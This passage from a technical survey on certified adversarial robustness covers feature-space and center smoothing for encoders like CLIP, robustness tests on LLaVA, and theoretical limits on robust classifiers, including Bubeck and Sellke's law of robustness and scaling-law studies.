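Suppose there are 100 possible features, each with weight 1 in the label, and a given input contains four of them. If every hidden unit responds to only one feature, the units for the other 96 stay off. An attack of length ε can then change the score by at most about 2ε, since four weights of 1 form a vector of length √4. If each unit responds to five features, the active units may expose 20 features to the attacker, which raises the limit to √20 ε, or about 4.5ε. If every unit were active, the limit would be 10ε.

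Many networks whose units respond to a mix of features fit clean data almost perfectly, so ordinary training need not separate the features. Xing and colleagues prove that in a network with nearly the lowest possible loss under attack, almost every unit must respond to a single feature. The same separation occurs in contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell whether two views show the same object. There, the benefit comes almost entirely from attacks on pairs that show different objects.

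Once the units are perfectly separated, training a new head on clean data is enough for good robustness. The proof holds only if the new task uses the same hidden features, which may explain why robustness carried over unevenly to the new tasks that Nern and colleagues tested.

### Certifying the features

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply randomized smoothing to the encoder instead of the whole classifier. They scale each feature vector to length 1 and define the smoothed encoder Φ̂(x) as the average of Φ(x + η) over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ. The robustness score of an image is

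S = ½ (1 + the average cosine similarity between Φ(x + η) and Φ(x)).

For every perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε, they prove that

cos(Φ̂(x + δ), Φ(x)) ≥ 2F(z(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

where F is the standard normal distribution function and z is its inverse, as long as z(S) > ε/σ. The bound compares the smoothed feature of the attacked image with the original encoder's feature of the clean image.

The proof reuses the basic smoothing theorem, which also holds for functions with values between 0 and 1. If we keep Φ(x) fixed and shift only the noisy image by δ, z of the score can fall by at most ε/σ. The lowered score gives the inner product of Φ̂(x + δ) and Φ(x). Because Φ̂(x + δ) is an average of unit vectors, its length is at most 1, so its cosine similarity with Φ(x) is at least as large as this inner product when that product is positive.

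If the noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 to the clean feature, S is 0.95 and z(S) is 1.645. With ε/σ = 0.5, we get F(1.145) = 0.874, so the cosine similarity under attack is at least about 0.75.

Pretrained encoders often have low scores because they were not trained on noisy images. Xia and colleagues therefore put a small denoising network before the frozen encoder and another small network after it to correct the features. With σ = 0.5, these additions raised the average radius within which CLIP's cosine similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5. The radius rose from 0.101 to 0.455.

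Their certificates are statistically weaker than those of ordinary smoothing because they estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies but describe no confidence bound for it. Applying a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of 0.001 would lower S in the example from 0.95 to about 0.93, and the guaranteed cosine similarity from 0.75 to 0.68.

### From cosine similarity to a label

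A head that compares cosine similarities has flat boundaries in feature space, so we can calculate how far a feature may turn before the label changes. Let m be the normalised margin at the clean feature. The label stays the same if the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features exceeds

γ = √(1 − m²).

Combining this with the encoder bound gives the certificate

σ (z(S) − z((1 + γ)/2)).

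A guaranteed cosine similarity of 0.75 therefore protects the label only if m is above 0.66. This is hard to achieve when the class vectors are close together. Suppose an image's feature coincides exactly with its correct text, and a rival text has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the correct one. The normalised margin is then only 0.32 and γ is 0.95. With S = 0.95, we could not certify this image at any radius.

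The table gives certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius. Classification uses σ = 0.5, and retrieval (finding the right caption for a photograph) uses σ = 0.25.

| Encoder and task | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 50 ImageNet classes | 95.9% | 79.0% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| SigLIP 2, 50 ImageNet classes | 97.7% | 85.6% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| CLIP, caption retrieval | 56.1% | 10.8% | 9.3% | – |
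| SigLIP 2, caption retrieval | 67.7% | 20.6% | 16.0% | – |

The classification results are close to those of ordinary smoothing on the same encoders, which certified 73.3% at radius 0.5 with CLIP, but the encoder bound alone cannot explain them. The formula requires z(S) > 2 for a radius of 1, however wide the margin. An image with such a score would have a guaranteed cosine similarity above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.66, and only 9.2% of images had that guarantee even at 0.625. The 50.0% certified at radius 1 must therefore rely on a score measured after the trained head, which transforms the features before comparing them with the classes. Such a certificate applies only to that classifier.

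Retrieval is a better test of reuse because it compares CLIP's image features directly with its text features. Far fewer images are certified, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the many captions with similar meanings. Even so, the certified share of 10.8% is surprisingly high, because certifying the perfectly matched image above at radius 0.25 would require its noisy copies to have an average cosine similarity above 0.997 to the clean feature.

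### What holds for language models

Nobody has proved that LLaVA's answers stay the same when its encoder satisfies this bound. Xia and colleagues tested LLaVA and OpenFlamingo only with attacks and leave certification of free-form text to future work. Smoothing with eight noisy copies per image increased LLaVA's time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. The table gives results on 100 images under FOA, the strongest of their three attacks, which is designed to make the model describe a different picture.

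| Encoder in LLaVA | Cosine similarity to its own clean feature | Correct captions | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.388 | 1% | 94% |
| FARE | 0.504 | 19% | 51% |
| TeCoA | 0.674 | 21% | 37% |
| CLIP, smoothed | 0.587 | 65% | 6% |

TeCoA's features moved less than those of smoothed CLIP, but its captions were much worse. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifts the features as a whole, so that even stable features differ from those the language model was trained on.

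The attack budget was 16/255 in ℓ∞, four times the largest budget used to train FARE. On a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows a perturbation of ℓ2 length 24, about 90 times the average radius within which CLIP's cosine similarity was guaranteed to stay above 0.5 with the same noise. The certificates therefore do not explain why LLaVA resisted the attack. A stronger attack may lower these results. When Xia and colleagues attacked a smoothed CLIP encoder's features directly with σ = 0.5, perturbations of length 16 pushed the cosine similarity below 0.5 for 99.4% of images.

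### Center smoothing and smoothed embeddings

Two earlier methods also bound how far a network's output can move. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) applies to any type of output for which distance can be measured, including images and sets. Its smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input.

Suppose a ball of radius R around the clean output still contains more than half of the outputs after any allowed attack. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the attacked input's outputs then has a radius of at most R. The two balls must overlap, since one contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so their centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre is often too slow, so the program picks the sample with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the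 bound to 3R.

This method worked well for a face detector, whose bounding boxes were guaranteed to overlap the original box by at least 80% under attacks twice as large as σ. It is less suited to features of length 1. If the noisy features have cosine similarity 0.9 to the clean feature and their remaining components are perpendicular to one another, any two of them are 0.62 apart. The bound is then about 1.85, close to the maximum distance of 2 between unit vectors. The method's advantage is that it does not require features of a fixed length.

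*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) averages unit-length features, as Feature-Space Smoothing does. The averaged feature provably has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, for any encoder. The classification head averages the features of a few labelled examples per class and picks the class with the nearest average. The boundaries between classes are therefore flat, and the distance from an input's averaged feature to the nearest boundary, divided by the Lipschitz constant, is a certified radius.

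Their printed formula for that distance contains an error. If c₁ is the nearest class average and c₂ is a rival, the distance from the feature g to their boundary is

(‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖),

but the paper squares the norm in the denominator, both in the theorem and in the algorithm. If the class averages are 0.5 apart, this doubles the radius and makes the certificate invalid. As with any linear head, the minimum should also cover all rivals, not only the runner-up. The Lipschitz bound itself is unaffected.

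With the correct distance, this approach can certify a much larger radius than Feature-Space Smoothing. Suppose S is 0.95 and the normalised margin is 0.5 at the clean feature and 0.45 at the averaged feature. Feature-Space Smoothing gives a radius of 0.15σ, while the Lipschitz bound gives 0.45σ/0.8, or 0.56σ. Feature-Space Smoothing summarises the effect of noise in a single number, so its bound must allow for the feature moving straight towards the boundary. Measuring the margin after averaging shows how much of the movement affects the head's decision.

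### What a reusable guarantee must state

No guarantee about an encoder alone can make the decisions of every possible head robust. If an attacker can change an input's features at all, some linear head has a decision boundary between the original and changed features. The encoder's supplier can therefore guarantee only that the features stay within a certain region, and each user has to check that their head makes the same decision throughout that region.

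For this check to work, the guarantee must describe the features that the head receives. A bound on cosine similarity is enough for a head that ignores feature length, but not for LLaVA, which uses unscaled features from many image patches. If an existing head is kept, the region must also be centred on the original clean feature or on another feature that the user can compute and test. The guarantee must also cover the averaging that the system performs, because a theorem about the exact average does not directly apply to a system that averages eight noisy copies.

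For linear heads, smoothed embeddings come close to meeting these requirements. The supplier states σ and provides the averaged feature. The user computes the head's normalised margin at that feature and multiplies it by 1.25σ to get a certified radius, with an allowance for sampling error. The same noisy features can be reused for every new head, so most of the computation is done only once per image.

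A language model requires a much longer check because it selects each word from a list of scores. A guarantee for a 20-word caption requires the top word at each of the 20 steps to keep the highest score for every feature in the region. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so the user would have to bound the language model over that region.

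## Limits on what any robust classifier can achieve

On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks classify nearly every clean test image correctly, but SortNet, the best of the certified networks at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, certifies only 40.4% of test images. Better methods might close this gap, or a mathematical limit might prevent any classifier from closing it. Several theorems seem to describe such a limit, but whether each applies to real images depends on its assumptions about the data or the classifier.

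### Linear classifiers and classes with similar averages

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, bounded the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose two classes are equally common and a linear classifier decides between them by the sign of w · x. If μ_A and μ_B are the average inputs of the two classes, the average distance is at most

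½‖μ_A − μ_B‖ + 2MR,

where R is the error rate and M is the length of the longest input.

The proof starts from the distance between an input x and the decision boundary, |w · x|/‖w‖. If the classifier makes no errors, w · x is positive for class A and negative for class B, so the average distance is w · (μ_A − μ_B)/(2‖w‖). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most ½‖μ_A − μ_B‖. Each misclassified input has the wrong sign in this average, and correcting the sign adds at most 2M to that input's term.

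Two classes can have nearly the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of images with one bright line, vertical in class A and horizontal in class B. The background value is slightly above zero in class A and slightly below zero in class B. Suppose the images have 2 × 2 pixels, the line is 1 brighter than the background, and the background values are 0.05 and −0.05. A linear classifier can separate the classes by total brightness without any errors, but a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to change its label. No other error-free linear classifier does better. A quadratic classifier can use the score

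(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃),

where x₁ and x₄ are diagonally opposite pixels, as are x₂ and x₃. This score is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one. To change its sign, an attacker has to make two opposite pixels equal, which takes a perturbation of length 0.71.

Fawzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained classifiers to separate handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. A linear classifier had a 7.0% error rate, and attacks changed its label with perturbations of average length 0.08. A more flexible classifier with a Gaussian kernel had a 0.5% error rate, and changing its label took perturbations of length 0.32, making it four times as robust.

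The theorem therefore limits the linear heads of deep networks, but not the networks as a whole. If a linear head separates two equally common classes without errors, its average normalised margin is at most half the distance between the classes' average features. To get wider margins, we have to change the encoder.

### Most possible images lie near a boundary

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) make no assumptions about the classifier. They consider any class that contains at most half of all possible n × n images with h colour channels, a condition that all classes but at most one must meet. They prove that, for any c > 0, less than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in such a class keep their label under every change to 2 + c√h · n colour values. A second theorem gives a bound in the ℓ2 norm that depends on the number of brightness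 steps.

The table shows how large a change is enough to relabel more than 99% of the images in such a class, assuming 256 brightness steps.

| Image size | Colour values in the image | Values to change | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 92 | 3.7 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 633 | 6.3 |

These changes are small compared with the typical distance between random images, but they are larger than most budgets in use. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow ℓ2 lengths of at most 1.7, while the ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows 6.1, which is close to the bound. The theorem gives no useful limit in the ℓ∞ norm itself, because the bound there approaches the full range of brightness.

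A more serious objection is that nearly all possible images look like random static. Dai and Gifford use a classifier to show that their bound on the number of changed values is nearly optimal. The classifier checks whether the sum of an image's colour values is above or below half the maximum. In a random 32 × 32 colour image, the average value is typically within about 0.005 of one half, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.3 is usually enough to change the label. A photograph of snow with an average value of 0.8 is at an ℓ2 distance of 16.6 from the boundary. The theorem would still hold if every natural photograph were among the 1% of images it leaves out, so it does not limit certified accuracy on a test set of photographs.

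The theorem also applies to human vision. Suppose a person labels images and leaves static unlabelled. The labelled images then make up less than half of all possible images, so a small change could turn most of them into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, where a few pixels convey the meaning.

### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more errors on clean images than ordinary networks do. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which this trade-off is unavoidable. One strong feature gives the correct label most of the time, and many weak features each average r in one class and −r in the other. A classifier can be very accurate by combining the weak features, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2r can shift them all to match their distribution in the other class. A classifier that ignores the weak features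 avoids this attack, but it cannot be more accurate than the strong feature alone.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels.

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
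| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, though the figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

They then prove that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest class. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the correct class stays nearest. For CIFAR-10, where the separation is 0.212, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255.

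This proof assumes that we know every possible image in each class. With only the training images, the same rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be wrong even when the classes are far apart. For example, a test image may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class and 0.3 from the nearest one of its own. The construction also works for arbitrary labels if differently labelled images are far enough apart. It therefore shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that we can learn one from the available data.

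Learning seems to be the harder part. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step gradient attack on 93.5% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. The network could therefore represent robust decisions for almost all the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Yang and colleagues reduced this gap with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, that network had not already reached an unavoidable trade-off between them.

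Robust learning may need much more data than ordinary learning, even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for linear classifiers. For some well-separated problems, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on the input dimension, but the number needed for robustness grows in proportion to it.

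### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. They make three assumptions:

- **Noisy labels.** Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error σ² above zero.
- **Isoperimetry.** A function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. This is true, for example, of inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.
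- **Bounded parameters.** The network's output depends smoothly on p parameters, none of them extremely large.

Suppose the network fits n training examples with d coordinates each, and its average squared error is ε below the noise level σ². With high probability, its Lipschitz constant L is then at least of order

(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms.

The main idea of the proof is to fix one function and choose labels of 1 and −1 at random. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be close to 1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others unless L is large. The probability that it fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

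MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The table covers the case where ε/σ and the omitted factors equal 1 and inputs have a length of about 1. A network that fits labels of ±1 then has a Lipschitz certificate of 1/L.

| Parameters | Smallest L | Largest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| 47 million | 1 | 1 |

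The omitted constants matter. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit but unoptimised constants. For 60,000 parameters, even with the most favourable values for the noise and the logarithm and an isoperimetry constant of 1, the lower bound on L is only about 0.03. This is no real restriction, so the law is useful for showing how the required size grows but not for calculating the minimum size of a particular network.

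Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments, but stress that the comparison is speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law suggests one to ten million parameters for MNIST. In earlier experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million.

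For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images. The usual 1,000-class version has about 1.3 million training images, which lowers the estimate to between one and ten billion. The largest LipNeXt model has two billion parameters, but it certifies only 22.4% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1. This is consistent with the law, which gives a size that is necessary but not sufficient. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random features, a simple type of model that stays fragile at every size.

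The law also doesn't directly limit how robust a classifier's labels are. The Lipschitz constant depends on where the network is steepest, so a network could have one very steep region and still be robust at almost every input. Von Berg and colleagues close this gap by bounding the average distance to the decision boundary. They consider a finite family of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which roughly corresponds to the number of parameters. If one of them fits the training labels better than any classifier in the family can predict new ones, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. This theorem also assumes isoperimetry and leads to the same estimate of about nd parameters.

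The factor d comes from the isoperimetry assumption, which Wu, Huang and Zhang removed in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). Peter reports that their bound for arbitrary inputs in a bounded region is of order √(n/p), so it no longer implies that robustness requires more parameters than training examples. A second bound, independent of p, grows only as n^(1/d), which is about 1.01 for MNIST.

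The 2026 theorems extend the law without changing its basic form. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. It proves that L is at least of order √(n/m) for m units, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof relies on the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L changing by at most 2L at a kink, so a function with small L cannot have large kinks, whatever the network's original weights. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that the law fails for three layers with unlimited weights. Peter extends the law to dependent examples and to networks with several outputs. With K outputs, the general bound on L is weaker by a factor of √K.

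### Stable networks that exist but have a different size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, argue that standard deep learning produces unstable networks even when stable and accurate ones exist. They construct special two-class problems and special distributions of inputs. They also fix the number of layers and units in a ReLU network and assume a very large dataset. With high probability, the following statements are then all true:

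- Some network with this architecture labels all the training and validation points correctly.
- Every network with this architecture gives a wrong answer very close to at least q of these points. The perturbation can be as small as we like if we choose the distribution accordingly, and it changes at most two coordinates.
- A network of another size correctly labels every point and a small region around it.

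The second statement covers every setting of the weights, so neither adversarial training nor a better optimiser can help. The problem is the fixed architecture, because no choice of its weights gives the stable network. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the size of the network must depend on the data.

The theorem does not apply to deep networks trained on realistic amounts of data. The required number of data points is at least a constant C times

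(q × (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × …)^(3/2),

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. The paper does not give a value for C. If C is 1, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units needs about a million points for q = 1 and a billion for q = 100. The theorem then guarantees only 100 failures among a billion points, which would hardly affect certified accuracy. With ten hidden layers of 500 units, the required number of points is about 10⁴⁰.

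The stable network is also guaranteed to be stable only under very small perturbations. With C = 1, a million training points and a 10% chance that the theorem's conclusions fail, the guaranteed radius is 10⁻²⁸, far below any perturbation budget in use.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for some standard training problems, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can find it with probability above one half. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that training on photographs is such a problem.

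### Data, compute and ambiguous images

Experiments give a more direct estimate of how far current methods can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

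A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from 71% for the previous best. Brau and colleagues still called this result the state of the art in October 2026. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 74% network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 modern graphics processors about 3,000 years.

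This forecast covers one training method and one type of network, so a more efficient method could change it. The task itself also seems to limit accuracy, because some attacked images no longer fit their original label. In a small study, people looked at attacked images that had fooled the best network. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images have this problem, so human accuracy under attack is also about 90%. In one example, people did not agree that an altered picture of a horse still showed a horse.

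This complicates the argument from class separation. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are at least 0.21 apart, but a perturbation of only 8/255 (0.031) can apparently turn some images into ones that people classify differently. The altered images are not in the dataset, so Yang and colleagues could not have found them by measuring distances within it. If we count them as possible inputs, the classes are not separated at this budget. A classifier with 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 would then be excessively invariant, because it would have to keep the original label on all of them.

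More training data improves certified networks steadily but slowly. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. If these are percentage points and the trend continues, gaining 30 points would take six doublings, from 50,000 images to 3.2 million. The trend must eventually slow, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

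### Which limits apply to current guarantees

No general theorem explains why certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40% when the best adversarially trained network reaches 74% under attack. Part of the gap may come from vulnerabilities that the attacks missed, since 74% is only an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy. The rest comes from the difficulty of proving robustness and from the restrictions that make networks easier to certify. The human study suggests a limit near 90% on what is worth certifying at this budget, which is above both figures.

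Network size does not seem to be the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, where nd is about 154 million. Some LipNeXt models are larger than that, and generated images raised certified accuracy more than extra parameters did. The law of Bubeck and Sellke may be more relevant on ImageNet, where certified accuracy still rises with network size. But the law restricts only networks whose training error is below the noise level, so stopping training earlier can avoid the restriction.

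The limits that clearly hold are specific to particular methods. The ℓ∞ radius that randomized smoothing can certify shrinks as the dimension grows, and exact verification is NP-complete in the worst case. If an encoder maps two inputs of different classes to the same features, no head can classify both correctly. Randomized smoothing only has to estimate how often the network predicts each label under noise, and the number of samples needed for a given precision does not depend on the dimension. Sutton and colleagues suggest that certifying robustness with random noise may take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, but this is true of searching for a rare failure of the original network, which randomized smoothing does not need to do.
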